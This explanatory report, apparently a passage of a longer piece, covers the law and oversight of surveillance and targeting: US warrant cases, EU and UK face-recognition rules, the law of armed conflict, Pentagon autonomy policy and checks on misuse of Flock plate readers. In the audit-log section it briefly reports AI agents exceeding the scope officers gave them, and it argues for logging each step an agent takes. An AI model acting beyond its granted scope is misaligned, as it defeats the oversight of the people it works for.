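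In January 2026 Amodei sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of his proposed limits, based on how Claude behaves and where it fails. An officer who later let Claude choose targets unsupervised could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable. Such a warning from a supplier closes part of Matthias's gap. A law that required developers to disclose their test results, but let the military decide what limits to set, would work just as well.

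A ban on lawful surveillance is different because it settles a public question in a private contract. The parties can change it without telling the public, and the next supplier may not ask for it. But a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" also settles that question, by permitting whatever Congress has not yet forbidden. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute would apply to every supplier and could give people the government watches a right to sue, which neither company's contract is known to do.

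## What does the law require before a person is tracked or attacked?

Most of the law on pursuit applies when officials collect information about someone and when they arrest or attack that person. Much less of it governs what the software does in between, such as ranking addresses or forecasting a route.

### Phone records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant to obtain data if doing so counts as a search. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may look at. The amendment sets no requirements for obtaining data in ways that do not count as a search.

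For decades, most data held by companies fell outside the amendment because of the third-party doctrine, under which people who give information to a company give up their privacy in it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), federal agents investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. Their court order required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that obtaining the records was a search, because they revealed almost everywhere he had been and people cannot realistically live without a phone. The Court still allowed police to get such records without a warrant in emergencies, including the pursuit of a fleeing suspect, and did not decide whether they need a warrant for less than a week of records.

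In Carpenter's case police had a suspect and wanted his movements. In *Chatrie v. United States* they had a place and wanted a suspect. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), and he seemed to be talking on a phone beforehand. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for every phone in an area. It had three steps:

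1. Google listed, without names, the phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before or after the robbery. There were 19, according to Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant to use*.
2. Officers narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the circle.
3. Google named the owners of three phones. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight after it.

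On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. According to the official summary, Google's location history recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on, while the mast records in Carpenter's case placed a phone in a sector of at least an eighth of a square mile. That is more than 250 times the area of a circle with a 20-metre radius.

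The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. The Court answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a church, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police learn. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. The Court was not persuaded, because Google repeatedly prompted users to accept it and often warned that their devices would not work correctly without it. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* tells investigators that there is now no exception for short periods.

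The ruling does not decide whether geofence warrants are legal. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, including whether it met the probable cause and particularity requirements. If exactly one of the 19 phones belonged to the robber, each had about a 5 percent chance of being his before police knew anything else. The Supreme Court held in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) that police cannot search someone just for being near a suspect. Prosecutors can reply that a warrant needs probable cause to expect evidence in the place searched, and that Google's records for that hour very probably identified the robber. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejected that reasoning in 2024 and held that the Constitution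 forbids all geofence warrants.

Even if Chatrie wins this argument, his conviction may stand. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unlawful but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

### Number plates, aircraft and purchased data

A licence-plate reader photographs what any bystander could see, and in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the Supreme Court held that following a car on public roads is not a search. State and federal judges have since considered how many cameras would make such tracking a search. In 2020 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed police to use four readers on the bridges to Cape Cod without a warrant, but wrote that police would need one for a dense enough network. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that police did not yet need a warrant to use the more than 170 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

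*Chatrie* came after the Norfolk ruling and helps drivers because the Supreme Court no longer accepts that taking a small selection from a large store of past movements is harmless. Flock's customers make such a selection when they pick a time and place, as investigators did with Google's data. But *Chatrie* doesn't help drivers on the amount of data collected, because cameras record far less than a phone does. Police had nine readings of Martin Cole's Honda in a week, whereas Google's location history would contain about 5,000 positions for a phone in that time, some of them indoors. Jacobs quotes Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, the law professor who warned of "agentic policing", as saying that *Chatrie* "plants the seeds for arguments" that other mass surveillance might need a warrant. He was thinking of crime centres with cameras on every corner.

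Courts have also had to consider scale when police film from the air. The Supreme Court held in the 1980s that police may look into a garden from an aircraft in public airspace. In 2020, Baltimore's police used planes to photograph about 90 percent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared as single pixels, but analysts could follow a pixel from a crime scene to a house and keep the pictures for 45 days. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held by eight votes to seven that using these records was a search.

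Police probably don't need a warrant to follow Cole along the street with a drone for ten minutes, because this is closer to tracking the car in *Knotts* than to flying surveillance planes over Baltimore. They are more likely to need one to zoom in on a fenced garden. In 2024 Alaska's Supreme Court held that the state's constitution requires police to get a warrant before using a zoom lens to photograph the land around a home from a plane.

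Police can try to avoid the warrant question by buying location data from brokers, who get it from many phone apps. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that companies were legally compelled to hand over, so neither settled whether a purchase counts as a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data on open sale. *Chatrie* weakened that position, because the Court based its decision on the phone owner's expectation of privacy, which does not disappear when the police buy the data. A user who accepts an app's terms has made much the same choice as Chatrie did.

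The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict them. Privacy lawyers have a weaker argument for protecting the address histories that skip tracers buy, since a list of past homes reveals much less than a phone's movements.

### What an arrest warrant permits

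Police have a warrant for Cole's arrest, but it does not let them look for him everywhere. Under *Payton v. New York* (1980), officers may enter the home where he lives if they have reason to believe he is inside. Under *Steagald v. United States* (1981), they need a separate search warrant to look for him in somebody else's home, unless a resident consents or there is an emergency. So it matters whether Cole has moved into his sister's house or is only visiting. Appeals courts disagree about how sure officers must be that a suspect lives at an address, and none has said whether a broker's record with a 73 percent chance of being right would be enough. The arrest warrant also does not require a phone company to reveal where his phone is.

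ICE mostly uses administrative warrants, which immigration officials sign instead of judges. The long-standing view was that these warrants do not allow officers to force their way into a home. In a May 2025 memorandum, which the Associated Press reported in January 2026, ICE claimed that they do if the person sought has a final removal order. If ICE acts on that claim, a skip tracer's wrong address can lead to a forced entry without a judge having seen the evidence.

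### Live face recognition in Europe

The European Union regulates the technology directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has forbidden police to use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
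- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

The list includes murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and "organised or armed robbery". Police could therefore look for Cole this way if he had used a gun or belonged to a gang, but probably not if he had robbed a shop alone and unarmed. The list does not include bank fraud, the offence for which Fargo's police wrongly sought Angela Lipps.

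Before each use, police must obtain approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. They must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limit it in time, area and the people sought. In an urgent case they may start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, including the results. Even with approval, police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on the software's output alone. That would rule out an arrest like Lipps's, where detectives had no other evidence.

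Police can use these exceptions only after their member state writes them into national law, and few states had done so in the first year. The German state of Hesse passed a law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main railway station the following July. With a judge's order, they searched for missing people, victims of serious crimes and people thought to be planning terrorism. In 2025, Hungary extended face recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. This is hard to reconcile with Article 5 unless the police compare the pictures too late for the search to count as live.

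The Act treats searches of stored footage more leniently, and it does not apply to military or national-security uses. The ban covers only law enforcement and those acting on its behalf. If a private group ran the cameras and chose some of the names, as with Project NOLA, it could be unclear whether the group was acting for law enforcement and so covered by the ban.

Britain has no statute specifically on live face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, within the limits of human-rights, data-protection and equality law. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found one force's use unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. Forces responded by writing more detailed policies. Under national police guidance, each deployment is approved by an officer normally ranked superintendent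 or above, and no judge is involved. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025.

The Metropolitan Police could not run its present operation under Article 5. Its watch list holds about 18,000 people, including some under court-imposed conditions whom nobody suspects of a new crime. An EU force would have to justify the search for each person to an outside authority. The EU rule thus restricts the list more tightly. But it sets no maximum rate of false matches, and London's low rate would not make its deployments lawful in the EU.

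### Attacking someone in an armed conflict

The main rules on attacks come from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept that much of its content binds them as customary law. Four rules matter most for an attack on a particular person:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, or at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting.
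- **Doubt:** if it is doubtful whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat him as one.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure that a man is a junior fighter, and software located him at home an hour ago. In the past, 80 percent of men located this way at that time of day were still there an hour later. If the two uncertainties are independent, a bomb on the house would have a 72 percent chance of killing a fighter, and the man's wife and three children would be in the house even if he had left or was not a fighter.

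The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. A fighter in an organised armed group can be a lawful target even when asleep, but on the Red Cross's influential reading this applies only to members whose continuing role is to fight. A police officer or civil servant who works for the same organisation is a civilian. The law sets no percentage, whether 90 or any other, at which doubt ends, and governments disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed protected. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has told commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A score based only on phone habits is poor support for setting that presumption aside.

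The age of a location fix is judged mainly under the rule on precautions. No rule sets an expiry time. If a nearby drone could confirm within ten minutes that the man is there, checking is feasible and the commander must do it. He might also be able to wait until the man leaves the house alone. If the target were a senior commander about to disappear, and no aircraft could get a view of the building, an hour-old fix might be the best available. The seven-hour gap in the Gaza case is hard to defend because there was so much time to look again.

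Outdated information also affects proportionality. The chance of killing a fighter has dropped to 72 percent, so the commander can expect less military advantage, but the danger to the family has not changed. If the fighter is junior, the advantage was small to begin with. A standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target, which Abraham's sources described and the Israeli army denies, would not satisfy this rule, because the law requires a judgement about each attack. If anyone sees the man drive away before the bomb falls, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike.

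Courts judge a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have known at the time. A strike that kills the wrong person is therefore not automatically illegal, but it may be if the attackers failed to gather information they could easily have obtained.

### When human-rights law governs instead

Outside armed conflict, officials may not kill someone because of who he is or what group he belongs to. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of firearms, they may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In the US, under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may use lethal force against a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he threatens serious harm to others. A high match score cannot meet either test because it relates only to the man's identity and doesn't indicate what he is about to do.

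Fighting between two states normally counts as an armed conflict from the start. Fighting against an armed group counts only if the group is organised and the violence is intense. Governments disagree about less clear cases, and the United States in particular has claimed wartime powers against al-Qaeda members far from any battlefield.

The European Court of Human Rights has also examined the planning behind a killing. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because its planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The same reasoning would apply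 to planners who told an armed team that a software match was certain.

Some judges apply a similar restraint within an armed conflict. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army may kill a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities only if it has well-verified information and cannot arrest him without undue risk to its soldiers. The court also required an independent investigation afterwards, which is impossible if nobody checks who was killed.

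### Directive 3000.09

The American military's rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023). It does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then selects individual targets without further human approval.

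Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected generally don't need this approval, but they still need testing and a legal review. This group would usually include a drone that finishes its attack on a locked target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

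The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only finds people unless that software is part of a weapon. If the Pentagon bought a program like Lavender, the senior reviews would not apply, even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. The directive would cover the same recognition software if it were built into a missile.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues only for tighter definitions, because officials and critics use "autonomous weapon" to mean different things. The Pentagon has an opportunity to close the gap because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review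 every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. Any version would be an internal policy that the Pentagon could change, and would give victims no right to sue.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed one for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument", but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal form.

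Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. All 128 members must agree to any decision, so a single government can block one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

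The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. The treaty would forbid a drone that hunts someone by his face without further human involvement, but not a program that gives an officer his address. Governments discussed such programs separately in Geneva earlier in 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026), the options included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The governments agreed on neither. A complete ban on AI in targeting would remove software that might help staff notice civilians near a target, which makes it hard to support even for governments worried about Gaza.

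### The tasks each body of law covers

| Body of law | Pursuit tasks it regulates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Fourth Amendment | Locating people through phone records; following them across a city from the air, in one appeals circuit | Identifying people by face or plate in public; prediction; purchased location data |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Identifying and locating people through live biometrics in public | Predicting routes; following people by their clothes or cars |
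| UK law | Identifying and locating people by face, through general privacy and equality law | Specific limits on whom police may list and for which crimes |
| Law of targeting | All four tasks, if an attack relies on them | Surveillance that does not lead to an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Identifying, locating and following by a weapon | The same tasks when separate software performs them |

Predicting where a person will go is subject to the fewest rules. Article 5 bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime, but not software that predicts which road they will take. European data-protection law covers the personal records used in a forecast but doesn't set a standard for its accuracy. Police could therefore use the Dutch interception program without first showing that it predicts routes better than an experienced dispatcher.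 If it sent them after the wrong car, a court would ask whether the officers had grounds to stop the driver, and might never learn that they had relied on a program's prediction.

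## Which checks have caught misuse, and which have failed?

Courts see only the pursuits that end in a prosecution or lawsuit, so most misuse of a tracking system has to be discovered another way. In the summer of 2024, an officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's number plate in Flock's network at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times combined. A colleague saw her car on his screen and warned him he could get into trouble, according to court records described in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*.

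Nobody knows how common misuse is. In May 2026 Flock's spokesman, Paris Lewbel, said there had been fewer than 15 misuse cases among 140,000 users (FOX6 News, *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*). By the end of July, Georgia alone had arrested at least 20 officials (Reason, 2026, *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials for Misusing the Flock Surveillance*). In August The Washington Post counted nearly 50 officers charged or accused nationwide (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*). The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, lists more than 100 incidents, but that total includes wrongful stops (Ingraham, 2026, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse*).

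In September Flock told Senator Josh Hawley that it keeps no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026). So Lewbel's figure in May probably included only cases the company had heard about.

### A reason for every search

Flock asks officers why they are searching, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the case file. But sheriff's staff in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, entered only "investigation", or a misspelling of it, for more than 6,700 searches in 19 months. Other entries included "hunt" and "nathan". In Urban Milwaukee's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that nobody could tell whether such a search was for an ex-partner.

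Flock has since replaced the text box with a menu of offences. The menu prevents vague answers, but an officer can still choose a false one. Investigators allege that an officer in Haines City, Florida, searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, about once a day. According to FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails as police misuse of license plate readers draws*, he gave reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under investigation. He reportedly said he wanted to know where his children were.

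On 13 August 2026 Flock announced that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). A dishonest officer could enter the code of an unrelated case, but a reviewer could then open that case and check whether the plate is connected to it. Software linked to the department's records could make the same check before running the search, but Flock did not mention this in its announcement.

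### Audit logs

Flock's log records who searched, when and why. It supplied the evidence against a Milwaukee officer who looked up a romantic partner's location 124 times, a figure that Scripps News' *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* takes from court documents. The officer was able to make all 124 searches because the log doesn't block searches and reveals misuse only if someone reads it.

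Outsiders have often caught misuse. EFF obtained logs covering June 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had used anti-Romani terms in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026) reports that Chicago's police ran more than 23,000 searches in three months. The city has no contract with Flock and no rules for such searches, because officers rely on data shared by private camera owners and other police departments. The station got the logs only after months of requests.

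Few agencies could review every search. Police searched the data from San Jose's 474 cameras nearly 2.5 million times in the second half of 2025, according to an Institute for Justice lawsuit. That is about 13,500 searches a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than 50 full-time reviewers, though the agencies that made the searches would share that work.

Reviewers who rely on a log also assume that the account holder made the search and still had a right to. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that a former sheriff's employee in Effingham County, Georgia, allegedly got into the system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had left. Flock made a second login step compulsory in August. That protects against stolen passwords, but departments must still close the accounts of people who leave.

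When an officer uses an AI agent, the log should record the officer's request, each search the agent ran, what it returned and which results the agent discarded. If an officer asks an agent to find where Martin Cole has been staying, the agent may look up his sister's car, her neighbours and three other men with his name. An auditor who sees only the request would find one reasonable question about a man with a warrant. In 2026, developers and outside testers reported agents that went beyond the scope they had been given, so the request is not a reliable guide to what the agent did. According to TechRadar's account of WIRED's reconstruction, Flock's OS Investigate records all queries for auditing, but it is unclear whether that includes the model's own steps.

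### Flagging unusual searches

Since April 2026 a Flock tool called Audit Assistance has searched the logs for odd patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by off-duty officers, and sent them to an administrator in the same department. Savannah's police fired six employees after the tool flagged possible misuse, and the city's mayor wrote that the safeguards had worked. The employees were accused of looking up friends and family, and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras.

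The Savannah case is among the best evidence that any of Flock's changes has worked, but it shows only that the tool catches some misuse. The ACLU points out in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) that nobody has independently evaluated the tool, which could be catching 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The number of known cases may also have risen because reporters and police chiefs started looking for them.

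There is no evidence yet that misuse has fallen. Most of the August changes take effect only at the end of 2026, and cases were still emerging in November. *Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports that a sergeant in North Little Rock, Arkansas, lost his job that month for personal use of plate data. About a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on voluntarily by August. Comparing them with the rest would prove little, because departments that volunteer may already be stricter. Flock could learn more by turning the tool on in the remaining departments in random order and having reviewers check a random sample of each department's searches before and after.

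False alarms are another problem. Suppose 140 of Flock's 140,000 users misuse it in a given month, and the tool flags 80 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Administrators would receive about 112 correct flags and 1,400 false ones, so an administrator who dismissed a flag without investigating would usually be right. Legitimate searches can also look unusual. Milwaukee's internal audit for April listed 24 "outlier uses", including searches for a homicide suspect and for the car used to abduct a five-year-old.

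Police in McDonough, Georgia, cleared all 32 searches their audit had flagged but did not explain why the searches had needed review, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. All 32 may have been proper, but the public has only the department's word for it. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice told Reason that relying on such tools means "leaving the police to police themselves".

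Flock also plans to automatically lock out users whose searches look abnormal, though the feature was still in development in September. A lockout would have stopped the Haines City searches far sooner than a yearly audit. It could also shut out a detective during a kidnapping investigation, so departments will need an administrator on call who can restore access within minutes.

### Blocking forbidden queries

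Software can refuse a search before it runs. Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* describes a keyword filter that returns nothing from an agency's cameras if the search contains a blocked word. Flock introduced such a filter in June 2025 to stop searches for which a state forbids sharing data, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that the software would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. The filter probably still stops honest officers who don't know another state's law.

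WIRED's reconstruction of OS Investigate blocked some terms for race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar. 404 Media had found earlier free-text searches that mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation, which is a reason for such blocks. The real system may block more than the reconstruction did.

A list of words cannot catch a request that describes a group by its movements. An officer could ask for cars that park near a certain address every Friday at midday without typing "mosque" or "Muslim". Blocking searches around places of worship unless a supervisor approves them would be harder to evade, because that rule depends on the place searched, not the officer's wording.

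### Limits on sharing and retention

A Texas sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search*. Default settings make searches this wide possible. ASIS International describes a police chief who did not know his department had opted into nationwide searches until someone searched its data.

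Flock now lets each agency choose the offences for which others may search its cameras. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement. This rule relies on the outside officer to select the offence accurately, so it has the same weakness as the menu of reasons.

Deleting data early mainly protects people from searches of where they were months ago, and it works even against an officer who lies. It does little about someone who searches every day, as the Haines City officer allegedly did. Flock's seven-day default covers only new customers, and existing ones keep their current retention period unless they opt in. Langley supports the new default with a finding that officers make over 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week, but that finding leaves out searches for a known plate, which are the ones a stalker would make.

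Police object to short retention limits because victims often report crimes late. Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards* notes that California's police chiefs opposed even a 30-day limit, citing sexual assault and trafficking. Flock's answer is "Evidence Mode", which lets detectives preserve particular records for an active case but cannot recover a record that expired before anyone reported the crime. The ACLU worries that the feature might preserve everything a search returns, including the movements of people nobody suspects.

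Data from Troy, New York, give a rough idea of how a shorter retention limit would affect police work. The city's police reviewed 826 searches in 81 cases, 30 of which had led to an investigation, an arrest or recovered property. Based on the dates in WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026), a proposed 48-hour limit would have left enough data in about 19 of the 30 cases. In the other 11, police would probably have lost some or all of the data they searched. The dates do not show how many of those 11 cases depended on the cameras.

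### Outside tests and audits

Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products. Such a review can find ways for intruders to get in, but the officers in these cases had valid accounts. To test Audit Assistance, an outside team could stage misuse with a few departments' agreement, using volunteers' plates and plausible reasons, and count how many of the staged searches the tool flags. Flock also reports fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million plate alerts. That figure includes only mistakes that people noticed and reported to the company, so an independent tester would have to check a sample of all alerts to estimate the full error rate.

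A public auditor can demand records that journalists cannot get. California's state auditor examined four police agencies in *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) and found that they had not properly audited their own staff's searches. In Los Angeles, 99.9 percent of the 320 million stored images showed vehicles that were not on any list when they were photographed. The Troy audit was weaker because the police conducted it themselves. Council member Noreen McKee called it incomplete because it omitted details such as the outcome or report date for 51 of the 81 cases. The mayor replied that the council had received all 826 searches and had been "too lazy" to read them.

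### Publishing the records

More than 1,500 agencies have a public Flock page with their policy, retention period and search activity. These pages cannot replace an audit, because each agency is reporting on itself. Even official overseers can struggle to get audits. Victoria Camille, a Detroit police commissioner, asked for the department's Flock audits in August and was still waiting in October, according to CBS News Detroit's *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit*.

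Agencies object that disclosure can expose investigations, and that risk is real. Waukesha's sheriff refused to explain entries such as "hunt" because some of the cases were still active. Poorly redacted logs ended up on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website anyone could search, and some contained officers' names and the plates they had looked up. A suspect who found his own plate there would know that police were after him. 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* describes a separate leak, in which search engines displayed officers' reasons and some of the plates. The police response has made auditing harder. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible About Why They Use* describes warnings urging officers to give vague reasons for their searches.

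There are three ways to meet the objection:

- **Delayed release.** An agency can publish a search once the case closes or after a fixed period, with the plates removed to protect the drivers.
- **Cleared auditors.** An outsider with a security clearance can read the full log, including live cases, and publish only the findings.
- **Aggregate figures.** An agency can publish totals that identify no case, such as how many searches it flagged and how many it judged improper.

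Ordinary totals would have hidden the Haines City searches among thousands of others. Adding the largest number of times a single officer searched for the same plate would have revealed them without identifying anyone.

### Disclosure to the defence

A defendant has a stronger motive than an auditor to find a mistake, but he can look for one only if he knows that police used the software. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused. Courts disagree about how this rule applies to software matches. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused a defendant access to the other photographs that a face-recognition search had returned. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of the software, its error rates and the other candidates it had returned.

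The list of other candidates matters for cars as well as faces. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, a Florida woman described spending 13 days in jail after a Flock camera recorded her car near a fatal crash. Police were looking for a similar vehicle. Her lawyer would have wanted to know how many similar vehicles the cameras recorded that day.

### Stopping a programme

In August 2025 Illinois officials found that US border agents had been able to search the state's license plate data, which state law restricts. Flock, the camera company, then checked its own logs, and its chief executive, Garrett Langley, corrected the company's public statements. Evanston switched off its cameras and ended its contract. Madison Heights, Michigan, has disconnected its plate readers while it reviews their privacy and security. Campaigners counted more than 50 agencies or places that cancelled, suspended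 or rejected Flock between January and mid-August 2026.

Ending a contract stops a city from collecting data for everyone else, but its police may still search other people's cameras, as Chicago shows. To end the practice, a city must also forbid its officers to use those cameras. EFF warns in *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026) that Flock could reverse its own reforms if police customers threatened to move to a competitor. A state law would prevent that and also cover competitors.

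### What overseers of armed forces can see

The public cannot obtain military targeting logs through records requests. Some legislators can see secret material, but governments decide how much. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the 2015 drone strike that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. The committee accepted in *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) that Khan had posed a serious threat. But the government withheld key documents on how ministers had reached their decision, so the committee could not judge whether ministers had asked the right questions before approving the strike.

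Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, can question staff and read classified files. The defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations, though he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others.

Military investigators have the best access to evidence but also the strongest reason to protect colleagues. The Pentagon at first defended its 2021 strike on Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul. It admitted the mistake a week after The New York Times published evidence that he was an aid worker. The newspaper reconstructed his day from security camera footage and interviews, which would be much harder where reporters cannot go.

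Judging a system like Lavender requires knowing how many names it proposed, how many the reviewers rejected, and how often someone confirmed afterwards who had died. These figures are secret, but an army could give the totals to a legislative committee in private without naming a target or revealing a source.

Two Pentagon offices that could produce such figures have lost staff since 2025. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees weapons testing to shrink from about 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders prevent and investigate civilian deaths, was on a list for closure by March 2025, according to press reports. Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm, was among those who left that year. The centre is required by law, so the Pentagon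 cannot abolish it without Congress, but it can leave posts there unfilled.
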